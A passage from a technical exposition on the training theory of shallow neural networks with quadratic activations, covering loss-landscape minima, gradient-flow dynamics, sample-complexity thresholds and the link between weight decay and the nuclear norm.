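| −2, 1, 3 | −1.8, 1.2, 3.2 | 82.4 | 3 |
| −4, −2, 1 | −2.4, −0.4, 2.6 | 93.6 | 2 |

Two of the ten are local minima, and the one that keeps −4, −2 and 5 is suboptimal. It has one positive and two negative eigenvalues, whereas the best solution has two positive and one negative. Any continuous path between them must lose rank at some point, because an eigenvalue has to pass through zero to change sign.

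The solution that keeps 1, 3 and 5 would be a third local minimum under ‖A‖², because all its eigenvalues are positive and both dropped ones are negative. With Gaussian data, the shift of −1.2 changes the kept eigenvalue 1 to −0.2. The student then has a negative eigenvalue in a direction where the teacher's is positive, and rotating toward either dropped eigenvector lowers the loss. So changing the data distribution can change the type of a critical point even if the teacher stays the same. Arjevani and colleagues use what they call the teacher-metric discriminant to study how the qualitative behaviour of training depends on the teacher and the data distribution together.

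When no eigenvalue of the teacher is negative and all the student's output weights are positive, a narrow network has no bad minima under either distance. Dropping positive eigenvalues makes the shift positive, so all the student's eigenvalues stay positive, and every solution except the one with the r largest eigenvalues has a direction that lowers the loss. The bad minima in the example come from mixed signs, not from narrowness alone.

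### Idle neurons and 1,000 training runs

Training can also stop at a matrix of rank below r, with some neurons at zero. Suppose all three output weights in the example are positive. The best such student keeps only the eigenvalues 3 and 5, shrunk to 1.75 and 3.75, and its third neuron is at zero. Its output exceeds the teacher's by 2.5 on average, because it cannot represent the negative terms. Using the third neuron for the remaining positive eigenvalue, 1, would add to this excess and raise the loss above 54.5. If all three output weights are negative, the best student keeps only −4, shrunk to −1.67, and its other two neurons are at zero.

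Each combination of signs therefore has exactly one minimum:

- Three positive output weights lead to the solution with 3 and 5.
- Two positive and one negative lead to the best solution, with −4, 3 and 5.
- One positive and two negative lead to the solution with −4, −2 and 5.
- Three negative lead to the solution with −4 alone.

If we fixed the three signs at random, the student would have the right combination with probability 3/8. With trainable output weights, a neuron can change sign during training, but some starting points prevent this, as the previous section explained.

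Arjevani and colleagues compared their theory with 1,000 training runs, which reached four of the six minima that the theory predicts. A bar chart shows the share of runs that ended at each minimum, but they don't give the percentages. The example teacher yields the same numbers, six and four. Fitting it with matrices of rank exactly one, two and three gives two local minima at each rank, six in total. A student with three neurons can improve on the rank-one solution that keeps 5 and the rank-two solution that keeps −4 and 5, by using an idle neuron of either sign. The other four are the minima listed above.

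A bilinear unit avoids part of this problem because it always contributes one positive and one negative square. With Gaussian data and a fixed nonzero output coefficient, a single bilinear unit trained on the example teacher has only one solution that is a local minimum. This solution keeps the teacher's eigenvalues −4 and 5 but shifts them to −3.5 and 5.5. Its loss is 30, the lowest possible for a rank-two matrix.

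### What changes when the inputs are not Gaussian

The Gaussian distance has no preferred axes, since rotating a standard normal distribution doesn't change it. Most other distributions lack this symmetry. Suppose the inputs are independent with mean zero, and let μ₂ and μ₄ be the averages of their second and fourth powers. The loss is then

μ₂²[2‖A‖² + (tr A)²] + (μ₄ − 3μ₂²)(A₁₁² + … + A_dd²).

The second term is zero for Gaussian inputs, for which μ₄ = 3μ₂². If large values are more common than in a Gaussian, errors on the diagonal of S add extra loss, because a single huge input xᵢ affects the output mainly through Sᵢᵢxᵢ².

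Arjevani and colleagues use this effect to construct a landscape with many more critical points. When the inputs have very heavy tails (μ₄ ≥ 10dμ₂²) and the teacher has a suitable diagonal matrix, the loss for fitting it with a rank-one matrix has (3^d − 1)/2 critical points, compared with d for Gaussian inputs. For d = 10, that is 29,524 instead of 10.

These points can be found by writing S = wwᵀ. For a diagonal teacher, the loss depends on w only through the squares zᵢ = wᵢ², and it is a convex quadratic function of them. At a critical point, for each i, either wᵢ or the derivative of the loss with respect to zᵢ is zero. In the theorem's setting, a solution with positive zᵢ exists for every choice of which entries are nonzero. Each entry of w can therefore be zero, positive or negative, which gives 3^d combinations. Excluding w = 0 and counting w and −w once, because they give the same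 S, leaves (3^d − 1)/2 points.

For a teacher with diagonal entries 2 and 1, and inputs with μ₂ = 1 and μ₄ = 20, the formula gives four critical points. Two are near w = (1.43, 0) and w = (0, 1.05), with losses of about 20 and 80. The other two are near w = (1.39, 0.90) and w = (1.39, −0.90), each with a loss of about 7.1. These last two nearly match both diagonal entries of the teacher, and their off-diagonal errors add relatively little to the loss when the inputs are heavy-tailed. With Gaussian inputs, the best student would use only the first axis.

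None of these critical points is a bad minimum. Because the loss is convex in the squares, every critical point at which all entries of w are nonzero is a global minimum. At any other critical point, moving a zero entry away from zero lowers the loss. For d = 5, 16 of the 121 critical points are global minima and 105 are strict saddles. For d = 10, there are 512 global minima and 29,012 saddles. The Gaussian example above has only ten rank-three critical points, but one of them is a bad minimum, so the number of critical points is a poor measure of how easily training gets stuck.

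The 16 global minima for d = 5 fit equally well but are different functions, not reorderings of the same neurons, which matters for interpretation. In the two-input example, one solution detects roughly the sum of the inputs and the other roughly their difference, although the teacher treats the inputs separately. Neither solution keeps an eigenvector of the teacher. Whether a narrow student keeps some of the teacher's eigenvectors therefore depends on the data, even when the inputs are independent and examples are unlimited.

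Arjevani and colleagues also trained networks on uniformly distributed inputs and found 42 distinct end points, compared with 5 for Gaussian inputs. The heavy-tail theorem does not apply to uniform inputs, because their tails are lighter than Gaussian ones, with μ₄ = 1.8μ₂². The experiment shows that non-Gaussian inputs can increase the number of points where training ends, as well as the number of saddles it passes. The count is not enough to determine how many of the 42 are bad minima, because distinct end points can have equal losses.

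Algebraic geometers usually count critical points over the complex numbers, where the total is more stable. Graziani (2026), in *On the Euclidean Distance Degree of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, explains that this total is largest for a general distance and can drop for distances that share the symmetries of the problem. For rank-one fitting, the maximum is (3^d − 1)/2, so all possible critical points are real in the heavy-tailed example. In general, the complex count is only an upper limit on the number of isolated real critical points, and training can reach only real ones.

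### When the closest matrix is hard to find

For ‖A‖² or the Gaussian distance, one can compute the eigenvectors of T and compare the candidate solutions, but not every distance allows this shortcut. In *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard*, Gillis and Glineur (2010) study a distance that gives each entry of the error matrix its own weight. They prove that finding the closest matrix is NP-hard even when the approximation has rank one, and so is getting within a certain small error of the optimum.

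Their proof starts from the NP-hard problem of finding the largest block of ones in a matrix of zeros and ones, where the block's rows and columns need not be adjacent. A block of ones surrounded by zeros has rank one. If errors on the original matrix's zeros carry a very large weight, a good rank-one approximation must be close to zero there while covering as many ones as possible, so it reveals the largest block. Blocks that cannot be enlarged can become local minima. In Gillis and Glineur's three-by-three example, the matrix has rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and both zeros have weight 100. There are four blocks that cannot be enlarged and four local minima.

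The weighted problem is still easy to solve if each weight is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, because rescaling the rows and columns turns it into the unweighted problem.

The hardness theorem concerns rectangular matrices and distances whose weights can be chosen freely, so it does not apply directly to narrow quadratic networks. There, S is symmetric and the distance must come from the fourth moments of some input distribution. If the inputs are independent with mean zero, only μ₂ and μ₄ can be adjusted for each input. Unless P = NP, the theorem does rule out an efficient method that finds the best low-rank matrix for every distance, so any guarantee for narrow students must use something specific about the data or the teacher.

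## How gradient descent finds the target matrix

The points where training can stop don't determine how long training takes, or which solution it reaches when several fit the data equally well. For quadratic networks, we can often follow the whole path of training, because S follows an equation that involves W only through S. Unless stated otherwise, the output weights here are fixed at 1, so S = WᵀW is positive semidefinite, and the labels come from a teacher whose matrix T is also positive semidefinite. The path depends only on T and the starting point when data is unlimited, and also on the particular training examples when the training set is fixed.

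### An equation for S alone

Let G again be the gradient of the loss with respect to S. Gradient flow changes the weights at the rate −2WG, and applying the product rule to S = WᵀW gives

dS/dt = −2(GS + SG).

The right-hand side depends on the weights only through S. Two networks that start with the same S therefore compute the same function at every later time, even if their neurons differ. *Optimization and Generalization of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Functions* (Sarao Mannelli, Vanden-Eijnden and Zdeborová, 2020) derives the equation for both a finite training set and unlimited Gaussian data.

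Training S directly, as in linear regression, would change it at rate −G. The extra factors of S slow its change in every direction where S is still small. A direction in which S is exactly zero never changes, so the rank of S cannot grow during gradient flow.

### Large eigenvalues first

The equation is simplest with unlimited Gaussian data and centred networks, meaning that one subtracts each network's average output. A quarter of the average squared error then equals ½‖S − T‖², and G = S − T. If S starts with the same eigenvectors as T, for instance as a small multiple of the identity matrix, it keeps them. Each eigenvalue s of S follows

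ds/dt = 4s(λ − s),

where λ is the matching eigenvalue of T. This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it runs out of room. From a starting value s₀, the eigenvalue reaches half its target at time ln(λ/s₀ − 1)/(4λ).

| Target eigenvalue λ | Half learned, from s₀ = 10⁻⁴ | Half learned, from s₀ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 17.3 | 40.3 |
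| 0.01 | 115 | 345 |

The network learns directions with larger eigenvalues first. At time 2.3, when it has half learned the eigenvalue 1, its value for the eigenvalue 0.1 has only grown from 0.0001 to 0.00025. Each direction is also learned rather suddenly. For λ = 1, the rise from 10% to 90% of the target takes 1.1 units of time from either start, so a smaller start delays the rise without slowing it. Direct regression on S does not learn the eigenvalues in this order, because ds/dt = λ − s brings every eigenvalue halfway to its target at about time 0.69 from a small start.

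If λ is zero, s shrinks, but very slowly, and eventually falls as 1/(4t). These leftover eigenvalues turn out to determine how training ends.

A bilinear layer with one output contains squared units of both signs, so its matrix is a difference P − N of two positive semidefinite matrices. In the aligned case, with fixed output weights of equal size, let p and q be matching eigenvalues of P and N, and let s = p − q. The same derivation gives dp/dt = 4p(λ − s) and dq/dt = −4q(λ − s), so the product pq stays constant. If p and q both start at 0.0001, s reaches half of λ at time 2.3 whether λ is 1 or −1. The order in which the network learns the eigenvalues then depends on their absolute size.

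The centred equation has an exact solution even from a random start, which isn't aligned with T. The equation is called the Oja flow, after a 1982 model for finding the principal components of data. Martin and colleagues (2026) use the known result that, if the target's eigenvalues are distinct, the student matrix ends up with the target's k largest positive eigenvalues and their eigenvectors from almost every start. If the target has fewer than k positive eigenvalues, the student ends up with all of them and its remaining eigenvalues go to zero.

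### Unlimited data without centring

Without centring, the loss also penalizes the error in the average output, which couples the eigenvalues:

dsᵢ/dt = 4sᵢ(λᵢ − sᵢ) + 2sᵢ(tr T − tr S).

The new term pushes all eigenvalues of S up or down by the same percentage. Suppose S starts as the identity, there are many inputs and T has low rank. The student's average output is then far too large, so all the eigenvalues first shrink together, including those needed to match T. Once tr S is small enough, those eigenvalues grow back exponentially. For a teacher with r eigenvalues equal to 1, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues estimate that the matching eigenvalues of S reach their targets at about time ln(2d)/(2r + 4), which is 1.3 for d = 1,000 and r = 1.

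For k ≥ d and a random start, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues proved that S converges to T and that the loss at time t is at most

L₀/(1 + cL₀t),

where L₀ is the initial loss and c is a positive constant. The proof takes c from the largest value that a certain error measure reaches along the whole path, so the bound doesn't give a training time in advance. They also proved that the loss eventually falls faster than 1/t. A less rigorous calculation gave the actual speed, which is 1/t² if r < d and exponential if T has full rank.

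Martin, Bach and Biroli (2023), in *On the Impact of Overparameterization*, extended this to students of any width. A student with k ≥ r neurons recovers T from almost every initialization, so recovery with unlimited data does not require k ≥ d. A student with k < r learns the teacher's top k eigenvectors but raises their eigenvalues by the shift derived in the previous section.

They also proved how fast the loss falls. If μ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of T, the loss falls at least as fast as

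- e^(−8μt) when k and r are both at least d,
- e^(−4μt) when k = r < d,
- 1/t² when k and d are both larger than r.

The last rate comes from the leftover eigenvalues, which each shrink in proportion to 1/t and appear squared in the loss. Extra neurons therefore slow the end of training, since a student with exactly r neurons has no leftover eigenvalues and its loss falls exponentially. To reduce the loss a hundredfold late in training, a student with spare neurons needs about ten times its training time so far, while a student with k = r and μ = 1 needs only about 1.2 more units of time.

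According to the same paper, k ≥ r is still enough in very high dimension, when k and r are fixed fractions of d, on a timescale proportional to d. The analysis assumes that the teacher's neurons are perpendicular and equally long, and that the student's neurons start out that way too. A student with half as many neurons as the teacher reaches an overlap of 0.71 with T, where 1 means perfect alignment. This is the highest overlap possible for a student of that width.

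### A small start keeps a wide student near low rank

A wide student may fit a finite training set exactly in many ways that don't match the teacher. *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations* (Li, Ma and Zhang, 2019; first released in 2017) proved that gradient descent from a small start reaches the fit that does match the teacher. In this result, the student has d neurons, the inputs are Gaussian, and S starts at ε²I for a small ε. The largest eigenvalue of T is 1 and its smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 1/κ.

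Given about dr⁵κ⁶ examples, up to logarithmic factors, a variant of gradient descent with step size η reaches a test error of at most a constant times dκε. This bound holds at every step between roughly κ ln(d/ε)/η and 1/(η√(dκε)). Shrinking ε lowers the bound and lengthens this window, while delaying its start only logarithmically. For d = 100, κ = 1 and ε = 10⁻¹⁰, the window runs from about 28/η to 10,000/η steps, ignoring constants.

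The proof compares gradient descent's path with the one it would take with unlimited data. On that second path, a small start keeps S close to a matrix of rank at most r, because the directions missing from T never grow. The training loss approximates the expected loss well for low-rank matrices, even with far too few examples to do so for all matrices. So the two paths stay close as long as S has nearly low rank, and their closeness in turn keeps S nearly low rank. Sampling errors make the unwanted directions grow, but only in proportion to their tiny current size, as with the weak eigenvalues in the table above. If one trained S directly, the errors would add to these directions regardless of their size. Li and colleagues note that gradient descent on S itself, even from a small start, converges to a solution that generalizes poorly.

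They prove a stronger theorem for a related problem, matrix sensing, where random Gaussian matrices replace the products xxᵀ. About dr² measurements are enough in that setting, if κ is treated as a constant. The proof requires the average squared measurement of any low-rank matrix X to be close to ‖X‖². For a quadratic network with Gaussian inputs, the trace term from the previous section breaks this property, so they had to modify gradient descent.

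The sample count for quadratic networks is very loose. With r = 10 and κ = 10, the factor r⁵κ⁶ is 10¹¹. The count dr⁵κ⁶ is then smaller than the number of free entries in S only if the network has more than about 200 billion inputs. The researchers suspected that the dependence on r could be improved, and described the theorem as the first of its kind for this problem. Its lasting contribution is the mechanism by which a student with d neurons behaves as if its rank were limited to r.

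### How many examples make the start irrelevant

Sarao Mannelli and colleagues studied when only one positive semidefinite matrix fits the training data exactly, so that the starting point no longer matters. They proved that for k ≥ d, gradient flow from a random start reaches zero training loss for any number of examples, using an argument close to the landscape proof for wide networks. Zero training loss guarantees that gradient flow has found the teacher's matrix T only if no other positive semidefinite matrix fits the data.

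Without the restriction to positive semidefinite matrices, a unique fit takes d(d+1)/2 examples. The restriction can reduce this number greatly. For example, if the teacher's output is always zero, a matrix S that fits an example x satisfies xᵀSx = 0. When S is positive semidefinite, this implies Sx = 0, so d linearly independent examples force S = 0. For d = 100, that is 100 examples instead of 5,050.

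For a teacher with one neuron and Gaussian inputs, the threshold is n = 2d. The theorem applies in the limit of large d with n/d fixed. For n/d up to 2, other exact fits exist with probability approaching 1. Above 2, the probability that T is the only exact fit stays positive, but the theorem doesn't show that it is close to 1.

The proof is geometric. If S fits the data but differs from T, then S − T has exactly one negative eigenvalue, and the equation xᵀ(S − T)x = 0 puts every example on the surface of an elliptical cone. Flipping an example's sign doesn't change its label, so we can move all the examples to the same half of the cone. None of them can then lie strictly inside the convex cone that the others span. But among many random vectors in d dimensions, only about 2d on average lie on the edges of the cone they span. With more than 2d examples, some may therefore fall inside, which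 would rule out S.

For a finite number of inputs d, the group predicts a threshold of 2d − 1 examples. They estimated the threshold by running gradient descent with more and more examples per input and extrapolating from the training times. For 4, 8, 16 and 32 inputs, they found 1.6, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.4 examples per input, compared with predictions of 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 and 1.97. The last two estimates are too high, which they attribute to very slow training near the threshold in larger networks.

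Recovering a single neuron from its squared outputs is a classic problem called phase retrieval. A companion study from 2020 found numerically that gradient descent needs at least about 7d examples if the student also has just one neuron. With 1,000 inputs, a student with a million weights succeeds with about 2,000 examples, while a student with 1,000 weights needs about 7,000. The extra neurons help by removing obstacles specific to gradient descent, not by adding information about the teacher. Without them, a different algorithm called approximate message passing needs only 1.13d examples.

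For wider teachers, the group conjectured that the threshold is

d(r + 1) − r(r + 1)/2.

A symmetric matrix has d(d+1)/2 free entries. On the d − r directions that T maps to zero, S − T cannot have negative eigenvalues. The paper assumes that this constraint removes the block's (d−r)(d−r−1)/2 off-diagonal entries from the count, as it does when the teacher is zero. For d = 100, the formula gives 199 examples when r = 1 and 585 when r = 5. The paper calls the argument nonrigorous because the block cannot be treated separately from the rest of the matrix. Simulations with up to 16 inputs agreed with the formula, but later work, described in the next section, shows that the formula gives too few examples when r is a sizeable fraction of d.

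### A loss barrier for teachers of full rank

If T has full rank, gradient descent has another safeguard. *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (2019) proves that, with unlimited standard normal data, every student matrix of rank below d has an average squared error of at least 2λ², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of T. A similar lower bound holds with high probability for a training set whose size is a large enough power of d.

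Gradient descent with small enough steps never raises the loss, so a run that starts below the barrier stays below it. There, S keeps full rank, and every full-rank point of zero gradient is a global minimum. The paper concludes that the number of steps needed for a given accuracy grows only polynomially with d. This guarantee is stronger than that of the landscape theorems because there are no strict saddles below the barrier.

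The difficult part is starting below the barrier. The paper does this for a random teacher and a student of the same width k, where k exceeds Cd² for a large constant C. The student starts at S = kI, which is close to T because the teacher has so many random neurons. The squared distance between kI and T grows as kd², while the barrier grows as k², so k must exceed a multiple of d² for the starting point to be below the barrier.

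The proof that the student recovers T from a finite training set also requires more than d¹⁸ examples, which is far from practical. According to the paper, this exponent can probably be lowered. If the teacher has low rank, λ is zero and there is no barrier.

### Many small steps add up to a power law

In large language models, the loss often falls smoothly, as a power of training time, data or model size. The eigenvalue equation instead predicts sudden steps. *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) proved that many such steps can add up to a smooth curve. In the paper's centred teacher, the j-th eigenvalue is proportional to j^(−γ), and the number of eigenvalues grows with d, but more slowly than d.

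With unlimited data, the student learns direction j at a time proportional to log d/λⱼ. The logarithm appears because a random start has only a tiny overlap with each teacher direction in high dimension. If time is measured in units of log d and γ > ½, the student has learned about t^(1/γ) directions by time t. The remaining loss is the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues still missing, so up to constant factors

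loss ≈ t^(−(2γ−1)/γ) + k^(−(2γ−1)).

The second term is what a student with k neurons cannot represent. For γ = 1 the formula becomes 1/t + 1/k. The first 10 directions then account for 94% of the initial loss and the first 100 for more than 99%. For γ < ½ the eigenvalues decay so slowly that the student must learn a fixed fraction of all r directions, which takes time proportional to r log d. When all eigenvalues are equal, the loss falls in a single drop instead of a smooth curve.

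The proof is difficult because a random start doesn't share the teacher's eigenvectors, so the eigenvalues don't evolve independently. The equation for S is a matrix Riccati equation, meaning the unknown matrix appears at most squared. Such an equation preserves order, so if one starting matrix exceeds another by a positive semidefinite matrix, it still does at all later times. Ben Arous and colleagues applied this to a related Riccati equation for the overlap between student and teacher. They bounded the random start above and below by starts aligned with the teacher's eigenvectors, whose entries follow separate scalar equations, and showed that both bounds approach the same limit as d grows.

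The paper's second theorem bounds the number of examples needed by online stochastic gradient descent. This algorithm uses each example only once, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. For γ > ½, the student needs d examples times a power of log d, which is close to the minimum possible. For γ < ½, the bound is dr^(1+γ) up to logarithmic factors, and the paper conjectures that dr would be enough. Methods that fit a quadratic function without adapting their features need about d² examples.

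Unlike ordinary training, the algorithm keeps the student's neurons perpendicular to each other and of length one after every step. It then uses roughly k² further examples to fit their lengths and orientation within the space they span. The group conjectures that ordinary training follows the same power laws. In a simulation with 3,200 inputs, 2,400 teacher directions and γ = 1, ordinary stochastic gradient descent with 3,200 examples per step also produced a power law.

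### Reusing the same examples in high dimension

Gradient descent usually passes over the same training set many times. S then no longer follows the simple equation, because the network's errors on the training examples depend on what it has already learned from them. In 2026, Martin and colleagues analysed this case for k and r proportional to d and n proportional to d². Unlike the unlimited-data equation, their equation for large d includes a random noise matrix and depends on all earlier values of S. They derived it with methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. They also replaced the matrices xxᵀ, after centring, by Gaussian matrices with the same mean and covariance. In simulations with 150 inputs, the original and Gaussian matrices gave very similar training curves.

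With weight decay, they assume that the memory fades over time. Late in training, gradient descent then behaves like an Oja flow whose target is T plus a random symmetric matrix. The variance of this noise is proportional to the final test error plus a term for label noise, and inversely proportional to n. The student learns the largest eigenvalues of this noisy copy of T, and any spare neurons fit positive eigenvalues from the noise. Gradient descent with 100 inputs closely matched the predicted errors and eigenvalues, even where they could not confirm that the assumption was stable.

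In simulations with noisy labels, the test error first fell and then rose, more strongly with more examples. Stopping early would have given a better network, even when training used weak weight decay.

The group also proved how quickly S approaches its limit under the Oja flow in high dimension, when the target's eigenvalues form a continuous spread. If the student has more neurons than the target has positive eigenvalues, the squared distance to the limit, divided by d, falls as 1/t³. This is because only eigenvalues within about 1/t of zero remain unsettled at time t. Their share is proportional to 1/t, and each contributes a squared error of about 1/t². With a narrower student, the flow must also separate the eigenvalues it keeps from almost equal ones that it drops. Mixing up such a pair produces a much larger error, so the squared distance falls only as 1/t.

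Without weight decay, the final test error in simulations with few examples depended strongly on the size of the initial weights. Martin and colleagues conjecture that this dependence disappears beyond the interpolation threshold, the number of examples at which the data no longer allow more than one exact fit. If the labels are noiseless, they expect a sufficiently narrow student to recover T with fewer examples, once n exceeds about dk − k²/2, the number of free parameters in a positive semidefinite matrix of rank k. In that range, other exact fits still exist near the teacher, but gradient flow doesn't converge to them, even without a penalty on the weights.

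## How many examples are needed, and what weight decay does to the solution

When a wide student has few training examples, many matrices fit them exactly, and gradient descent from small initial weights tends to find one of low rank. Weight decay has a similar effect and is easier to analyse, because it changes the loss, and theorists can study the new loss's minimum without tracking the training process. For students with at least d hidden units and Gaussian inputs, this approach gives the exact test error in the limit of large d.

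### From squared weights to the nuclear norm

Suppose again that all output weights are 1, so that S = WᵀW. The sum of the squared weights then equals the trace of S, as noted at the start, because the j-th diagonal entry of S is the sum of the squared weights on input j:

‖W‖² = tr S.

The trace of a symmetric matrix is also the sum of its eigenvalues. S has no negative eigenvalues, so its eigenvalues are its singular values, and their sum is the nuclear norm. Weight decay on W is therefore a nuclear-norm penalty on S.

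A simple example of this penalty's effect is estimating the teacher's matrix T from a noisy copy Y by choosing the positive semidefinite S that minimizes ½‖S − Y‖² + τ tr S. The best S keeps the eigenvectors of Y and replaces each eigenvalue y with max(y − τ, 0). For τ = 0.3, the eigenvalues 3, 1, 0.2 and −0.1 become 2.7, 0.7, 0 and 0. A penalty on the squared entries of S, ½τ‖S‖², would divide the positive eigenvalues by 1.3, leaving three above zero instead of two.

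If some output weights are 1 and others −1, with at least d of each, the penalty is still the nuclear norm. Erba and colleagues prove that the penalty for building S is smallest when positive neurons supply its positive eigenvalues and negative neurons supply its negative ones, and that this minimum is the sum of the eigenvalues' absolute values. If the output weights are also trained with weight decay, the smallest penalty for a neuron that supplies an eigenvalue s is a² + ‖w‖² ≈ 1.89|s|^(2/3). This favours low rank even more strongly, but it is not convex, so the results below assume fixed output weights.

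### A bound that does not depend on width

The earliest use of this link for quadratic networks seems to be a bound that Du and Lee proved in 2018. Suppose that weight decay keeps ‖W‖² at or below M², that the inputs are Gaussian and that the loss changes by at most L per unit change in the prediction. With high probability, and up to a logarithmic factor, the test loss then exceeds the training loss by at most a constant times

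L M² √(d/n).

Neither the number of hidden units nor the number of training steps appears in the bound. The labels need not come from a teacher.

The proof measures how well networks with a given M can match random labels of 1 and −1. The match is linear in S, and every S with trace M² is a weighted average of single neurons with squared length M². A wide network therefore cannot match random labels better than the best single neuron with the same total squared weight. That neuron's match depends on the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix, which standard results bound.

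For a teacher with r neurons of bounded length, M² grows in proportion to r, so the bound requires a number of examples proportional to dr². With d = 100 and r = 20, dr² is 40,000, about eight times the number of free entries in S. The bound explains why extra width does no harm, but it greatly overestimates how many examples the network needs.

### The exact test error

Erba and colleagues replaced the bound with an exact formula. They train a student network with k ≥ d hidden units and output weights of 1, using the squared error and weight decay. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels come from a positive semidefinite teacher plus random noise of variance Δ. Both networks are centred in the sense of the previous section. The theorem holds as d goes to infinity with n/d², r/d and k/d fixed.

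Let Z be a symmetric matrix of independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d (2/d on the diagonal). The trained matrix has, in the limit, the same eigenvalues as

(T + δZ − τI)₊,

where the subscript means that negative eigenvalues become zero. The student thus learns the teacher's matrix plus noise, with every eigenvalue reduced by the same amount τ and cut off at zero. This is the simple problem above with Y = T + δZ.

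Two numbers, δ and ε, remain to be found. Write λ for the strength of weight decay in the paper's scaling, τ = λε, and Q for tr(T²)/d. Let J(δ, τ) be the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the trained matrix, divided by d. Then δ and ε are the unique solution of

(4n/d²)δ − δ/ε = ∂J/∂δ,

Q + Δ/2 + (2n/d²)δ² − δ²/ε = J − τ ∂J/∂τ.

The equation for ∂J/∂δ sets the reduction τ. It is equivalent to

τ = λd²/(4(n − p)),

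where p is the effective number of free parameters, a measure of how strongly the trained matrix responds to noise. The reduction shrinks as the number of examples grows beyond p. The other equation sets the amount of noise. If E is the average squared error on new inputs, it amounts to

δ² = d²(Δ + E)/(4n).

The student's errors therefore act like additional label noise, and more examples average both out. E and δ depend on each other, so the solution is the pair of values that satisfies both relations. Martin and colleagues found noise of the same form late in training, as the previous section described.

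The best S is the same for any number of hidden units k ≥ d, provided that the penalty on S is equally strong. When k ≥ d, WᵀW can be any positive semidefinite matrix, and both the data term and the penalty depend on W only through S. The paper divides the network's output by √k, so λ must be adjusted when k changes to keep the penalty equally strong. A narrower network has the same minimum if the best S has rank at most k, although training may fail to find it.

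Erba and colleagues proved the theorem for any positive amount of weight decay. They showed that replacing the matrices xxᵀ − I with Gaussian matrices doesn't change the result in the limit. They then studied approximate message passing, an algorithm that converges to the minimum of this convex problem and whose errors follow simple equations in high dimension. Since a network with k ≥ d has no bad local minima, the formula also describes gradient descent once it has converged. With 300 inputs, the test errors of gradient descent closely matched the predicted ones, even where these were very small.

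### Four thresholds for one teacher

The theory involves several sample sizes that are easy to confuse. The example here has input dimension d = 100 and a teacher with 20 hidden units. The formulas hold in the limit of large d, so the numbers for this example are approximate.

For noiseless labels and r < d, the formula of Erba and colleagues for the interpolation threshold, beyond which T is the only exact fit, can be written as

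n = (rd − r²/2) + (d − r)²/4.

The term in brackets is the number of free parameters in a positive semidefinite matrix of rank r, here 1,800. The last term comes from the directions that T maps to zero. A symmetric matrix on those directions has about (d − r)²/2 free entries, and ruling out negative eigenvalues halves their contribution, to 1,600. The threshold is therefore about 3,400 examples, well below the 5,050 free entries of S.

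Setting r = 0 gives d²/4, or 2,500, which is also the number of random labels the network can fit. As label noise grows from very weak to much stronger than the teacher's signal, the threshold falls from 3,400 to 2,500. If the labels are noisy and weight decay is weak, the test error peaks sharply at the threshold.

The 2020 conjecture by Sarao Mannelli and colleagues gives only 1,890 examples for this teacher. In effect, it counts 80 parameters instead of 1,600 for the directions that T maps to zero. Erba and colleagues reject it for teachers whose width is proportional to d, because with fewer than 2,500 examples the network can fit even random labels, so the data cannot uniquely determine T.

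This comparison does not account for centring, which the 2020 networks lacked. Without centring, d independent examples force S = 0 when the teacher's output is always zero, as already shown. Centred data require only xᵀSx = tr S, which means all the examples lie on a common ellipsoid. Such an ellipsoid usually exists for up to about d²/4 random points. This difference explains why the one-neuron threshold of 2d from the previous section is so much lower than d²/4. Without centring, the average label also almost determines the trace of S. A heuristic count that includes this information gives about 2,560 examples for the 20-neuron teacher, which is closer to the conjecture but still above it.

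A student can recover T from fewer examples than it takes to make T the only exact fit. As weight decay goes to zero, the solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest nuclear norm, and with noiseless labels this fit equals T once n passes a lower threshold. For the 20-neuron teacher that threshold is about 2,560 examples, the same as the uncentred count, because in both cases a competing matrix must have a trace no larger than that of T.

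| For d = 100 and r = 20 | Examples |
|---|---|
| The best possible method recovers T | 1,800 |
| Random labels can no longer be fitted | 2,500 |
| The exact fit of smallest nuclear norm is T | 2,560 |
| T is the only exact fit | 3,400 |
| Free entries in S | 5,050 |

When the teacher's rank r is a tiny fraction of the input dimension d, the smallest-norm fit needs 3 × r × d examples. At higher ranks this rule overestimates. For the 20-neuron teacher it gives 6,000, which is more than the number of free entries. Even with d = 1,000 and r = 10, it gives 30,000, while the full formula gives about 23,000. In that case other exact fits exist until about 255,000 examples, so choosing the smallest-norm fit reduces the number needed by a factor of eleven.

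Erba and colleagues derived both thresholds by letting weight decay go to zero in their equations, a step that the theorem does not cover. The results agree with earlier work on fitting random labels and on recovering low-rank matrices from Gaussian measurements.

With noisy labels and a teacher of very low rank, the average squared error eventually falls as 3Δrd/n. One third of this error is noise in the learned directions. The other two thirds arise because the penalty that removes the noise also shrinks the learned eigenvalues by τ.

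A one-output bilinear layer with at least d units and fixed output coefficients of equal size can also represent negative eigenvalues. It can therefore fit about twice as many random labels, up to d²/2, which is also its interpolation threshold for any teacher. Weight decay still moves every eigenvalue toward zero by τ, stopping at zero. For the 20-neuron teacher, the smallest-norm fit needs about 2,900 examples instead of 2,560, because the student has to learn from the data that the teacher has no negative eigenvalues.

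### The best possible learner

Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, calculated the lowest average test error that any method can achieve. The method may know the number of teacher neurons and the distribution of their weights, but not the weights themselves. Without label noise, the error reaches zero at

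n = rd − r²/2 for r < d,

and at d²/2 for wider teachers. For the 20-neuron teacher this is 1,800 examples, exactly the number of free parameters, so the smallest-norm fit needs about 40% more data than necessary.

The gap is larger for low-rank teachers. The table compares the two methods when r is much smaller than d and the labels have no noise. An error of 1 means the method does no better than always predicting the average label.

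| Examples, n/(rd) | Best possible error | Error of the smallest-norm fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

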